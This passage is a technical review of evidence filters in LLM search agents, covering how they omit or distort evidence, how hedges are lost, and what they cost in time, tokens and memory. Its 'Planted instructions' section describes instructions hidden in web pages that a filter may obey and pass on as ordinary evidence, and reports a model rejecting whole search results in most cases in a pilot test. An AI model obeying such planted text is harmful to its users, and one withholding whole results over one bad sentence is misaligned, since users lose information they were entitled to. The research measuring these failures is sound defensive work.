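*GRASP* (2026) describes a system in which separate sub-agents answer the sub-questions in order. None can revise an earlier answer, so a wrong one passes to every later sub-agent. D2Plan can revise its plan, but only after a search fails. The search for Klaproth's birthday would succeed, so it would not trigger a revision.

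A filter may also make it more likely that a wrong name enters the next query. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tracked names from retrieved documents through 769 multi-step searches. Names found only in irrelevant documents reached the agent's next query 1.5% of the time, versus 6.1% for names that set relevant documents apart. Both figures are low partly because they count only exact matches. An agent reading raw documents has many names to choose from, but if a filter returns a single name, the reasoner will probably search for that one.

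Mistakes in reading can also take many steps to show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs of general-purpose agents back to the first error. In one collection, a misread observation took a median of 8.5 steps to produce a visible symptom, compared with 5 for an invented fact, though these figures come from only 10 and 25 cases, respectively. In 90% of its failed runs, one system, Magentic-One, had evidence against the error available but did not use it. In a filtered search, the filter may discard such evidence before the reasoner can see it.

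### Passages that never reached the agent

The most direct evidence on omissions comes from *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), which uses it to argue that agents should control their own filtering. Qian, Yang and colleagues followed individual passages through searches on BrowseComp-Plus, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the reasoner. For each query, the system retrieved up to 20 documents and kept the best 10, and a 0.8-billion-parameter model selected one passage from each.

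For 128 questions, a language model labelled the passages that supported the answer or a condition in the question. It had to quote the supporting words exactly, and a second pass checked its labels. This identified 370 supporting passages for 92 of the questions. All 370 passages had reached the extraction stage.

The extractor forwarded 153 of these passages (41.4%) at the first opportunity and another 59 (15.9%) in a later search. It never forwarded the remaining 158 (42.7%). Later searches recovered only 27.2% of the passages omitted at first.

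These figures probably overstate what a larger filter would lose. The extractor is much smaller than the filters in D2Plan and RECON, and its one-passage limit forces it to drop evidence when a page contains two supporting passages. An omitted passage may also repeat a fact the agent received elsewhere.

Average evidence recall doesn't show how many questions are missing some of their supporting passages. In *CURATOR* (2026), evidence recall averaged 65.1% per question, but only 30 of the 92 questions (33%) had all their supporting passages delivered. The paper calls this second measure complete-set coverage and reports it alongside evidence recall. Complete-set coverage is the better guide when an answer needs every passage.

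Qian and colleagues then tested whether the omissions mattered. For 55 questions, they replayed the search up to the first point where supporting passages were available and the extractor dropped at least one. They then continued each search twice, giving the agent the original response once and, the other time, a response in which a supporting passage replaced the one the extractor had selected from the same page. The query, the pages and the number of passages stayed the same.

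In the table, a complete omission means the original response contained none of the available supporting passages. The search counts for partial omissions are calculated from the published averages.

| Omission | Questions | Success, original | Success, repaired | Later searches, original | Later searches, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, first group | 19 | 57.9% | 84.2% | 11.05 | 2.84 |
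| Complete, second group | 11 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 10.18 | 5.64 |
| Complete, both groups | 30 | 63.3% | 80.0% | 10.73 | 3.87 |
| Partial, both groups | 25 | 88.0% | 88.0% | about 8.5 | about 9.4 |

Repairing complete omissions raised success by 16.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 33.3) and cut later searches by 64% (95% confidence interval 2.87 to 11.73 fewer searches). Over all 55 questions, success rose by 9.1 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 20.0.

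The gain in success is five questions, all from the first group. Qian and colleagues added the second group later and decided to combine the two after seeing both sets of results. The intervals do not account for this. The reduction in searches is more convincing because it appears in both groups. Even without the repair, the agent eventually answered 63.3% of these questions correctly, so a strong agent can often make up for an omission, but it may need many more searches.

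The result for partial omissions is harder to interpret and does not show that they are harmless. The agent already succeeded on 22 of the 25 questions, which left little room for improvement. The repair also replaced a passage instead of adding one. If the extractor had selected one supporting passage from a page and dropped another, the repair could remove the first to restore the second.

The effect of omissions also depends on how much the filter removes. *DetouR* (2026) classified the wrong answers of agents whose selection step kept almost all the retrieved evidence. Omissions by this step explained only 1.2% of the wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.9% on HotpotQA. In another 55% and 57%, respectively, the model answered incorrectly even though the context contained all the evidence needed. In the rest, the retriever had missed a page.

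### Whether a second search repairs the loss

Xu and colleagues checked 100 of RECON's summaries by hand, using questions from Natural Questions, and 14 had lost some of the information needed to answer. With a sample of this size, the true rate of loss could be from about 8% to 22%. The lost details were names, dates and numbers, and some summaries changed a compound phrase, for example by dropping the "or" from "hit points or health points". They do not say how common each kind of error was.

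The three failures printed in the paper cast some doubt on the count. One question is what HP means in the game *War and Order*, but the passages are about Hewlett-Packard, and the summary is correct that they do not explain the term. Another is the date of the next episode of *Scandal*, which is also missing from the printed passages. The third is who was African Footballer of the Year in 2014. The summary omitted the right name, Yaya Touré, but the printed text shows only that he won the award more than once. The passages are abridged, so the missing parts may have contained the answers. If they did not, the retriever caused at least two of the three failures.

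The check also covered only lost information, not false evidence. In the paper's example of a good summary, the filter's output states that the second series of *The A Word* has six episodes. This is correct, but the paper's description of the passages mentions the premiere, the DVD and the plot but not the number of episodes, so the filter may have supplied the number from its training.

Xu and colleagues reply that losses in the summary often do no harm, because the agent has learned to reword its query and search again when it lacks the answer. This works only if the reasoner notices the gap and the filter doesn't repeat its mistake. All three printed failures meet the first condition, since the filter wrote in each summary that the information was missing. But a summary that leaves out a date needed two steps later contains no such warning, and false evidence makes a second search seem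 unnecessary.

Let $e$ be the share of searches in which the filter loses evidence, $n$ the chance that the reasoner notices, and $s$ the chance that the next search delivers the evidence. The share of losses that remain is then

$$e(1-ns).$$

If the reasoner always notices a loss and the filter's second attempt is independent of its first, $n$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.86. RECON's loss rate then falls from 14% to 2%. If agents recover only 27% of what is lost, as Qian and colleagues found in their tracing, the loss rate falls to about 10%. The 10% estimate is rough, because their extractor was much smaller than RECON's and their agent may not have needed every omitted passage.

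If the filter reads the same passages for nearly the same query, its second attempt is unlikely to be independent of its first. A substantially different query makes independence more likely, but weak agents often fail to write one. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured the distance between the vectors of agents' successive queries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its queries most, averaging 0.38. GPT-4.1 Nano averaged 0.10 and often gave up instead. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes an agent that made a mistake in an intermediate step, repeated the same futile search four times and then invented an answer.

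RECON's search counts do not show whether its agent searched again to recover details the filter had lost. On Natural Questions, its larger agent searched 1.96 times per question, against 2.10 for Search-R1, so any extra searches for lost details must have been offset by at least as many saved elsewhere. RECON's higher accuracy shows that the filter's benefits exceeded its losses in those tests, but not that second searches recovered the lost details.

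### How condensing hides signs of doubt

A filter can also summarize a document accurately and still pass on a falsehood, because a false document can be relevant to the query. Readers often judge such a document by its source, date or wording, and condensing can remove all three. Suppose that a search about the Orsen glassworks returns this invented forum post:

> I heard the Orsen works reopened last year. Can anyone confirm?

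A filter might condense a post that tentatively repeats a rumor to "The Orsen glassworks reopened last year." The reasoning model then receives no sign that the claim is hearsay or that its author was unsure, and it can't determine which year the post meant.

Such cues affect accuracy, as Hu and colleagues found when they hid the sources of true and false pages from GPT-5.4-mini. Several studies also show that condensing a text weakens its expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese health videos removed much of the speakers' conversational hedging. Formal expressions of uncertainty increased, but not enough to make up for the loss. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people rated a cautious text on artificial sweeteners as more credible after a chain of AI models had rewritten it. A filter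 rewrites a text only once, so its effect is probably smaller.

Keeping a claim's hedge is not always enough. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) studied models that condense information for later use, with claims such as "Alice is an admin". It traced the loss of hedges to the condensing step, but also found that nearly all the models were too ready to accept claims presented as hearsay, and only the strongest largely resisted.

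### Training a filter on false passages

Kim, Jung and Lee (2025), in *ACoRN*, trained a small summarizer to cope with false documents. They sometimes replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong name or value when at least two of the five passages retrieved for a question contained that answer. With $N$ such passages, each had a $1/(N+1)$ chance of being altered, and there was the same chance that none was. GPT-3.5 then wrote a summary from only the passages that still contained the correct answer, and the summarizer learned to produce that summary from all five.

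In one test, the summarizer received one passage with the correct answer and another with a wrong one. The table shows the exact-match scores of the model that answered from the summaries.

| Question set | Correct passage only | False passage added | False passage added, summarizer trained without altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 51.9 | 49.1 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA | 74.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
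| PopQA | 66.3 | 54.0 | 53.8 |

Training on altered passages recovered about 1.4 points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA and almost nothing on PopQA. On the full question sets with altered passages mixed in, it added 2.6 points on PopQA but made almost no difference on the other two. The benefit therefore seems small and inconsistent.

One reason may be that the text gives the summarizer little basis for choosing between a true passage and a false one. It can use what it learned earlier or notice awkward wording where the answer was replaced, but neither would help with a well-written falsehood about a recent event. Kim and colleagues also never altered a passage that was the only one containing the answer to a question, so the summarizer was not trained to reject a false statement that no other passage contradicted.

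### Masking misleading names

*From Extraction to Deduction* (ICML 2026) proposes removing only the doubtful part of a document. Its filter, the Critic, masks names and other details that could mislead but keeps the background. The Reasoner then has to work out the answer from what remains instead of copying it. If a page wrongly gives Vienna as Elias Varga's birthplace, the Critic can hide "Vienna" and keep the page's account of his family.

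The paper, which tests on adversarial benchmarks such as ConFiQA, reports a 25.99% accuracy gain in conflicting scenarios. The Critic must still identify which details are misleading. If it relies on its training data, it may mask a correct fact that is newer than that data. But a visible mask at least shows the reasoner that something is missing, unlike an ordinary omission.

### Planted instructions

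Some pages contain instructions meant for language models. In a filtered system, the reasoner does not read the page, so an instruction can reach it only through the filter. But if the filter obeys the instruction, the result reaches the reasoner as ordinary evidence, without the odd wording that might have raised suspicion.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built SelectBench, a test that mixes true evidence with false statements or planted instructions. They had Qwen3.5-4B read the search results directly and answer 325 SelectBench questions. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, with either fixed rules or another language model scoring its answers.

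| Outcome | Before training | Trained with rules | Trained with a model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 84.9% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Used forbidden content | 72.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Correct answer without forbidden content | 22.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Followed a planted instruction | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

Of the 276 correct answers before training, 203 came with forbidden content. A filter that read this badly could pass on a false fact along with the right one, and the false fact could mislead a later step. The 72.6% is probably too high, however, because the scoring program searched the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so it could count a false phrase that the model had only mentioned.

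Training raised the share of correct answers without forbidden content by 3 to 4 points. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons in the study, and resistance to planted instructions did not improve. (The last row covers only the 275 questions that contained one.)

A filter can also be too cautious. In a pilot test with unsafe content, the same model rejected the entire search result in 55% of cases, and a larger version did so in 70%. A filter that behaved this way would withhold a whole search result from the reasoning model because of one bad sentence.

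### Quotations and access to the originals

Requiring an exact quotation for each statement would expose some false evidence. In He and colleagues' example, the compressor could not have quoted a sentence saying that doctors diagnosed heart disease in October 1995, because the record contained none. Copied text also did better in Mody's tests, where citations were much more precise with extracts than with summaries. But quotations do not reveal omissions, and a filter can quote a false page exactly. If the filter also names the source, the reasoner can discount an unreliable page.

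The reasoner could also open the original documents when a summary seems doubtful. Roh and Han (2026) found in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* that agents do not always use this option. They gave GPT-5-mini short excerpts from search results and a tool for reading the full passages. With reasoning set to the minimum, the model often answered without opening any passages. They then added a rule that rejected any answer given before the agent had read at least one passage.

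| Question set | Answered without reading, out of 1,000 | Accuracy on these questions | Accuracy with forced reading | Change over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1% | 73.0% | +3.2 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42.1% | 62.1% | +5.3 points |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5% | 37.4% | +9.4 points |

With more reasoning, the agent usually read without being forced, and the rule stopped helping. In a smaller test with 100 questions per set, accuracy did not change on HotpotQA but fell by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, all eight answers that went from right to wrong came from runs that hit the step limit. A rule that sends the reasoner to the originals should therefore apply only when the reasoner has a reason for doubt, such as an unexpected name. The agents in these tests chose among excerpts, not summaries written by a filter, so the size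 of the benefit may differ with summaries.

### Stated confidence and second checks

A filter could state how sure it is of each fact. The best evidence on this remedy comes from a study of people working with an AI system, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). When researchers added hedges to exactly the statements that were wrong, people accepted 34% of those errors instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct statements barely changed. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, only 69% of the hedged statements were wrong. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. Acceptance of correct statements hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%.

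A stated confidence therefore helps only if it is accurate. In a search agent, misplaced doubt would probably lead to unnecessary searches. The reasoner must also take the stated confidence into account, and the results on hearsay suggest that many models would not do this reliably.

Another model can check the filter's output. In *CRITIC-R1*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to critique the output of retrieval systems, because they find that existing critics often give feedback that is too coarse. In a search agent, the check should come before the next query, since later steps tend to build on a wrong name. In a single chosen example from *PRO-Step*, a check after each step caught a wrong intermediate conclusion early, and the agent changed course and found the answer.

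A checker also makes mistakes. In FAIR-RAG, the agent that judged whether the evidence was sufficient caused far more wrong answers than the filter did. A checker needs the documents to detect false evidence. To detect an omission, it must read the passages that the filter discarded, which repeats much of the filter's work.

Checking only "not found" verdicts would limit this extra work. A different model could reread the same passages before the reasoner searches again. Qian and colleagues' experiment suggests that repairs are most useful for these verdicts, because restoring evidence when the filter had omitted all of it reduced the number of searches by about seven per question. However, their repair used passages already known to support the answer, so a real checker would recover less.

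## What a filter costs in time, tokens and memory

A filter adds a model call to every search, and the reasoner cannot continue until that call has finished. If the filter writes a summary, writing it usually takes up most of the wait, because a language model can process the text it reads in parallel but writes one token at a time. Everything that enters the reasoner's context stays there, so a shorter text reduces the computation in every later step.

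### Five searches counted in tokens

Suppose an agent searches five times, each search returns 1,000 tokens, and the filter condenses them to 200. This is close to D2Plan's situation on FRAMES, where Luo and colleagues measured 4.89 searches per question and a context of 5,180 tokens without a filter. After each search, the reasoner reads all the results so far. Leaving aside the question and the reasoner's own words, it reads

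$$1{,}000+2{,}000+3{,}000+4{,}000+5{,}000=15{,}000$$

tokens without a filter, and

$$200+400+600+800+1{,}000=3{,}000$$

with one. The filter itself reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000. The two models together therefore process 9,000 tokens, 40% fewer than the unfiltered reasoner.

The saving in money is smaller, because providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In August 2025, GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to He and colleagues. At those prices, the filter's 1,000 written tokens cost as much as 4,000 read ones. If the filter and the reasoner have the same prices, the total cost equals that of 12,000 read tokens, a saving of 20%.

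Many providers also store context the model has already processed and charge less when the model reads it again. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, a reasoner without a filter that reads 5,000 new tokens and 10,000 stored ones costs as much as 6,000 new tokens. With a filter, the reasoner's share falls to the equivalent of 1,200, but the filter still adds 9,000 because the documents are new to it every time. The filtered search now costs 70% more.

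| Cost in read tokens at the reasoner's full price | No filter | Filter at the same price | Filter at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount for stored context | 15,000 | 12,000 | 3,900 |
| Stored context at a tenth of the price | 6,000 | 10,200 | 2,100 |

A cheap filter still pays for itself with the discount, but it saves 3,900 instead of 11,100.

The same sum works for any search. Let $n$ be the number of searches, $D$ the length of the results of one search and $d$ their length after filtering. Let $c$ be the price of stored text as a fraction of the normal price, $w$ the price of a written token relative to a read one, and $p$ the filter's price relative to the reasoner's. The filter saves money if

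$$(D-d)\left(1+\frac{c\,(n-1)}{2}\right)>p\,(D+wd).$$

The left side is the average saving per search. The reasoner reads each result once as new text and then, on average, $(n-1)/2$ more times from storage. The right side is the filter's cost per search.

With the numbers above and a filter at the reasoner's price, filtering saves money from the fourth search onward if stored text is billed at full price, but only from the 27th if it is billed at a tenth of that. GPT-5 made roughly 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, which would not be enough at the discounted rate. With a single search, nothing is read again, so the filter saves money only if its price is below 44% of the reasoner's.

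### The API bill of a research pipeline

He and colleagues measured costs in a simplified pipeline for research reports, in which GPT-4o works from the compressors' summaries. With a three-billion-parameter compressor, the reports reached 99% of the quality score GPT-4o achieved from the raw search results, at 26% of the API cost. With the 14-billion-parameter compressor, the cost was 28.1%.

The pipeline searches in only one round, so GPT-4o reads the results once and a discount for stored context would hardly change the saving. The saving arises because He and colleagues count the compressors as free, which sets $p$ to zero in the formula above. Someone who rents the hardware for the compressors would save less. The figures also leave out a $0.12 fee per task for web searches. The fee applies to both versions, so including it would make the percentage saving smaller.

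The paper also reports that, on the patient records in LongHealth, a seven-billion-parameter compressor needs only 1.3% more computation per summary than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, because its summaries are much shorter. But the estimate multiplies the computation per token by the number of tokens written, which leaves out most of the work of reading the record. Each record runs to more than 5,000 words, and reading it takes several times as much computation with the larger model. The real increase in computation is therefore greater than 1.3%, although the larger model's shorter summaries do reduce the wait.

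### Timings for a single retrieval

Hwang and colleagues timed several compressors in 2024 on one A100 GPU, with five documents and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answering the questions. The figures are old, but they show how the compression method affects response time. Answering from the full documents took 1.03 seconds. With EXIT, which selects sentences, it took 0.79 seconds, including 0.36 seconds for the selection. With CompAct, a seven-billion-parameter model that summarizes the documents in several passes, it took about 8.4 seconds, nearly all of it spent on compression.

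EXIT was faster even though it did more computation. In a separate measurement, selecting sentences and answering took 38.4 trillion arithmetic operations, against 13.0 trillion for answering from the full documents, because EXIT rereads the whole document for every sentence it judges. But it judges the sentences in parallel and needs only one output token for each. CompAct used fewer operations than EXIT, 20.4 trillion, but took 12.9 seconds in that measurement because it writes its summaries token by token. Token and operation counts are therefore poor predictors of waiting time.

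EXIT could save only a quarter of a second, because a small model reads five short documents quickly and reads them only once. A filter can save more time when the reader is slower. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four GPUs, Hwang and colleagues measured 8.4 seconds without compression and 3.5 with EXIT. RECOMP's summarizer raised the average time from 1.0 to 1.8 seconds with the small reader but lowered it from 8.4 to 4.1 with the large one. CompAct was slower than using the full documents with both readers.

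Another reason a filter saves more over a long series of searches is that the text it removes from the first results would otherwise stay in the context for later searches. The filter itself uses about the same resources for each search, however late it comes.

### Measured times in search agents

Three systems have timings for complete searches. The last column of the table compares the average time per search with and without the filter and gives the change.

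| System and filter | Reasoner's context in tokens | Searches per question | Time | Change in time | Change in time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Plan, trained 3B | 5,180 → 1,979 | 4.89 → 4.70 | 432 → 345 s | −20% | −17% |
| D2Plan, trained 7B | 5,180 → 1,883 | 4.89 → 4.59 | 432 → 381 s | −12% | −6% |
| D2Plan, untrained 32B | 5,180 → 1,758 | 4.89 → 4.89 | 432 → 653 s | +51% | +51% |
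| RECON, trained 3B | 948 → 620 | 2.13 → 1.84 | 28.8 → 19.9 s | −31% | −20% |
| InfoFlow, untrained 3B | 2,372 → 1,310 | 1.93 → 3.07 | 12.2 → 10.2 min | −16% | −47% |
| InfoFlow, untrained 32B | 2,372 → 1,260 | 1.93 → 3.01 | 12.2 → 11.3 min | −7% | −41% |

The D2Plan times are for all 824 FRAMES questions on a server with eight A800 GPUs. A time of 432 seconds is about half a second per question, even though each question needed nearly five searches, so the server must have worked on many questions at once. The times therefore measure throughput rather than how long one user would wait for an answer.

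The RECON times are averages per question for the seven-billion-parameter agent over seven question sets. Xu and colleagues say that the extra delay is small because the summarizer works while searches are running. But it cannot summarize results before they arrive, so the overlap must be with searches for other questions. Someone who asks a single question would have to wait for each summary. The filter also shortened the agent's context by 35%, despite RECON's larger search budget. That figure excludes the passages that the summarizer reads.

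Luo and colleagues report InfoFlow's times in minutes per task. This is probably a mistake, because a three-billion-parameter model should not need 12 minutes to make two searches and read 2,372 tokens. The times are more likely to be for the whole test, which would not change the reported saving of 16.4%.

Context length does not predict these times well. D2Plan's 32B filter shortened the context the most but made the search much slower, while RECON shortened it only modestly and had the largest time saving. The papers on D2Plan and InfoFlow attribute their savings to self-attention, in which a model compares each token with all earlier ones. The total computation for self-attention grows with the square of the context length, but it matters little at these lengths. Comparing a new token with 5,180 earlier ones adds only about 7% to the other work that Qwen2.5-7B does for that token, according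 to the formula that He and colleagues use. The savings more plausibly came from the server having less old text to reprocess after each search, or from its being able to run more questions at once when their contexts were short.

### Cheaper searches and fewer searches

A filter can save time by making each search faster or by letting the reasoner finish in fewer searches. With D2Plan's 32B filter, the number of searches stayed at 4.89, so only the time per search changed. It rose, because running such a large filter took far more time than the shorter context saved. With the untrained 7B filter, the reasoner searched slightly more often (5.06 times), but the total time fell from 432 to 359 seconds because each search took less time.

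The trained 7B filter needed fewer searches than the untrained one but took longer, at 381 seconds. It probably wrote longer replies, since the reasoner's context was also longer. About half of the time it saved over the unfiltered system came from running fewer searches, and half from spending less time on each.

In RECON, fewer searches account for about two fifths of the average time saving. Most of that share comes from Bamboogle, the smallest set, where the average number of searches fell from 2.72 to 1.61. On the other six sets, searches fell by only 4% to 9%, while time fell by 28% to 34%. But Xu and colleagues compared two separately trained agents, so some of the difference may come from how much each agent learned to write.

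InfoFlow's time saving comes entirely from faster searches. With the 3B filter, the reasoner made 59% more searches and still finished sooner. If the number of searches had stayed the same, the time saving would probably have been much larger.

Fewer searches count as a saving only if the agent still finds the evidence, and on MuSiQue, the reasoner in Xue and colleagues' tests seems to have stopped too soon. If a filter leaves out needed evidence, the agent may also search again, and every further search needs another filter call. A filter that uses little time and few tokens per search can therefore use more of both over the whole run.

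Filtering can also shorten the reasoner's training, which involves a very large number of searches. Xu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter agent for 500 steps in 13.9 hours with the filter and 14.7 hours without it, a saving of 5.4%. This is much less than the saving when the agent is in use, perhaps because training also includes updating the agent's parameters, which takes time with or without a filter.

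### Memory for a second model

A separate filter has to stay in GPU memory alongside the reasoner. RECON's three-billion-parameter summarizer takes about 6 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. The D2Plan and InfoFlow papers both report that a seven-billion-parameter filter increases GPU memory use by about 20%. Luo and colleagues describe D2Plan's 12% time saving as a gain under the same computational budget, but the filtered system used this extra memory. An unfiltered system could have used it to process more questions at once.

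Shortening the context frees some memory, because a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. For Qwen2.5-7B, these take up about 57 kilobytes per token. D2Plan's trained 7B filter shortened the context by about 3,300 tokens, which frees about 190 megabytes for each question in progress. The filter's parameters take up about 15 gigabytes, so the server would have to work on around 80 questions at once to free that much memory, and more if the filter's own intermediate results are counted. A busy service might reach that number, but a person running an agent on one computer would not.

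Search-o1 uses the same model to reason and to read the documents, so it needs no second set of parameters. But this makes its filter as large as its reasoner, so a large reasoner would delay every search much as D2Plan's 32B filter did.

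## Letting the reasoner decide what it reads

Search-o1 needs no second set of parameters, but it still makes a separate call to read the documents after every search. Other designs drop that call or put it under the reasoner's control. The reasoner can write its own notes on the documents, choose what to open from short previews, or write programs that process the search results. It can also read everything and have old documents hidden later. The main argument for all four designs is that the reasoner can use its whole line of thought to judge a document, whereas a filter has only what the request contains.

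### Notes written by the reasoner

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, trained a search agent called AutoRefine to take notes. After each search, the agent receives three passages and summarizes the useful parts between two markers before it continues. The training reward is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. If there is no overlap but the notes contain the reference answer, the agent gets a reward of 0.1.

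The table shows average exact match for a three-billion-parameter agent with and without these two additions.

| Version | Three single-hop sets | Four multi-hop sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.475 | 0.189 | 0.312 |
| Notes | 0.477 | 0.301 | 0.376 |
| Notes and the extra reward | 0.512 | 0.325 | 0.405 |

Notes alone helped only with multi-hop questions, and some of that gain probably came from extra searching. The agent without notes is essentially Search-R1, which at this size settled on one search per question, while AutoRefine learned to make more than two. Writing down the known facts may lead to more searches by making a missing fact easier to notice.

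The notes are 100 to 200 tokens long, and the passages are 600 or more. Shi and colleagues' procedure doesn't delete the passages, so the notes make the context longer, although the researchers describe a large reduction in context length. The design avoids training, loading and waiting for a second model, but the reasoner still has to read every passage at least once, at its own per-token price.

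*SE-Search* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent revise a running memory after each search instead of writing separate notes. Adding the memory, with a reward for recording the right answer in it, raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 36.3%. AutoRefine gained 9.3 points from nearly the same change, so the benefit of note-taking is hard to estimate. With the memory, accuracy rose by 5.0 points on MuSiQue and 9.1 on Bamboogle but fell by 2.0 on TriviaQA and 3.5 on PopQA. The two losses could be due to chance, since each of those two test sets had only 500 questions. Rewarding short, varied queries added another 3.1 points to the average, more than the memory did.

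AutoRefine scored higher than RECON, which uses a separate filter, on the same seven question sets, with 0.405 against 0.347 for three-billion-parameter agents and 0.455 against 0.444 for seven-billion-parameter ones. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in their training algorithms and search limits, but it suggests that small agents can make gains like RECON's without a second model. Xue and colleagues also improved accuracy by using the reasoner's own model as the filter.

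*SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using an eight-billion-parameter agent that searches with images as well as text. The agent averaged 69.8% when it summarized web pages itself, 67.9% with a separate summarizer of the same size and 67.2% with a 30-billion-parameter one. On the same hardware, it was 28.5% faster without the separate eight-billion-parameter summarizer. However, the agent had trained on its own summaries, which put the other summarizers at a disadvantage. Scores on three of the four test sets are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions each, so the accuracy differences could be due to chance.

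### Choosing from previews

A reasoner that takes notes has to read a document before it can reject it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEEDS*, let the reasoner decide from a preview instead. Each search works as follows:

1. The reasoner writes a query, and the retriever returns ten candidates.
2. A program makes a preview of each one, of up to 60 tokens. It consists of the title and the stretch of text that shares the most words with the query. For web searches, the preview is the title and excerpt supplied by the search engine.
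3. The reasoner reads the previews and lists the candidates it wants to open. It may choose any number, including none, and need not follow the retriever's ranking.
4. The program adds the full text of those candidates to the context, and the reasoner continues.

For the query "element discovered in 1791", the preview of the titanium passage would probably show the sentence with that year, so the reasoner could open that passage and skip the other nine. But a preview can leave out the evidence if the passage uses different words from the query. The prompt therefore instructs the reasoner not to reject a relevant passage just because its preview lacks the answer.

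Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks. Six use a copy of Wikipedia divided into 100-word passages, with 2,625 questions in all. The reasoner was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from March 2025. In the table, the "plain agent" reads passages directly.

| Method | Average exact match | Passages read in full per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, top 3 passages | 37.5 | 7.7 |
| Plain agent, top 10 passages | 35.3 | 14.9 |
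| Plain agent, chooses how many top passages | 36.9 | 7.7 |
| MAIN-RAG's filter after every search | 38.7 | 11.0 |
| SEEDS | 41.6 | 3.1 |
| Search-o1 | 42.5 | 30.2 |
| SEEDS with Search-o1's reading step | 43.3 | 12.6 |

SEEDS beat MAIN-RAG's filter, which drops whole documents, by more than two standard errors. It scored slightly lower than Search-o1, which condenses all ten passages in a separate run, but Search-o1 had the advantage of answering from memory whenever a search ended without an answer. Combining previews with Search-o1's reading step gave the best result, with only 16 more correct answers than Search-o1 alone.

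The passage counts overstate the saving because they leave out the previews. Ten previews take up to 600 tokens, so the two searches that SEEDS made per question add up to about 1,200. With the 528 tokens of full text, the total could reach about 1,700, more than the 1,267 tokens read by the plain agent that chose how many top passages to read. Shorter previews might work just as well. On the four sets where Liu and colleagues varied the preview, titles alone averaged 44.2% and the standard previews 44.0%.

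Previews save more on the web, where pages are much longer. The other three benchmarks are BrowseComp, its Chinese version and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Adding previews to Search-o1 raised average accuracy from 9.3% to 11.8% and cut the number of pages fetched per question from 27.8 to 8.3.

Small models may need training to choose well. Liu and colleagues first taught a seven-billion-parameter model the procedure with worked examples. On training questions, the model then opened only 32% of the useful documents it saw in previews for Natural Questions and 42% for HotpotQA. By the end of reinforcement learning, these shares had risen to 74% and 88%.

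OpenAI's commercial web search tool divides the work similarly, with separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within a page.

### Programs that process the results

Qian and colleagues traced the passages that a fixed pipeline failed to deliver, then built the Programmatic Search Agent, which lets the reasoner control the pipeline. At each turn, the reasoner writes a short program from five operations: retrieve documents, filter them by fields such as the title, rerank them, extract passages and remove duplicates. The results are stored outside the reasoner's context. The reasoner sees only the names, types and sizes of the stored collections, plus any results its program selects to show it.

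In one published run, the question concerned a First World War battle and the commander of a New Zealand force. The agent ran two searches and stored 20 merged results, but displayed detailed notes on only four. None of these was about the general Alexander Godley. Its next program went back to the store without a new search. In simplified form:

```
focus = filter(stored results, title is one of three named pages)
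ranked = rerank(focus)
evidence = extract(ranked, "which force Godley commanded")
show evidence
```

This returned two passages, including the missing evidence that Godley had commanded the force. If a fixed filter had omitted his page, the agent would have had to search again, and the filter might still have left the page out.

Qian and colleagues compared three agents, using five reasoners from 2026 without further training. The first sends queries to a fixed pipeline. The second has the same five operations and store as the third, the Programmatic Search Agent, but must take a new turn for each step that depends on an earlier one.

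| Benchmark | Fixed pipeline | Separate tool calls | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek-Eval, 300 questions | 77.53% | 79.73% | 81.53% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 830 questions | 47.90% | 48.12% | 55.45% |

Programs raised accuracy over the fixed pipeline by 4.00 and 7.56 points (before rounding), and all five reasoners improved on both benchmarks. The BrowseComp-Plus averages are strongly affected by Qwen3.8-Flash, which gained 15.1 points with programs but lost 10.1 with separate tool calls. Without it, the averages are 51.5% for the fixed pipeline, 54.3% for separate tool calls and 57.2% for programs, so about half of the improvement came from access to the operations and half from combining them in programs.

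At the final step, the reasoner's context had 28.3% fewer tokens on InfoSeek-Eval and 33.9% fewer on BrowseComp-Plus. These figures don't measure the total resources used during the run. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, retrieval requests per question fell from 43.5 to 30.9 on BrowseComp-Plus but rose from 9.1 to 9.8 on InfoSeek-Eval.

The agent also needs enough turns to use its programs well. With Qwen3.8-Flash on 128 questions, it scored 12 to 13 points higher than the fixed pipeline when it had 30 to 50 turns. With ten turns, it scored 35.2%, below the fixed pipeline's 39.1%. Across these tests, 27 of the agent's 640 runs failed to execute properly, compared with one for the fixed pipeline.

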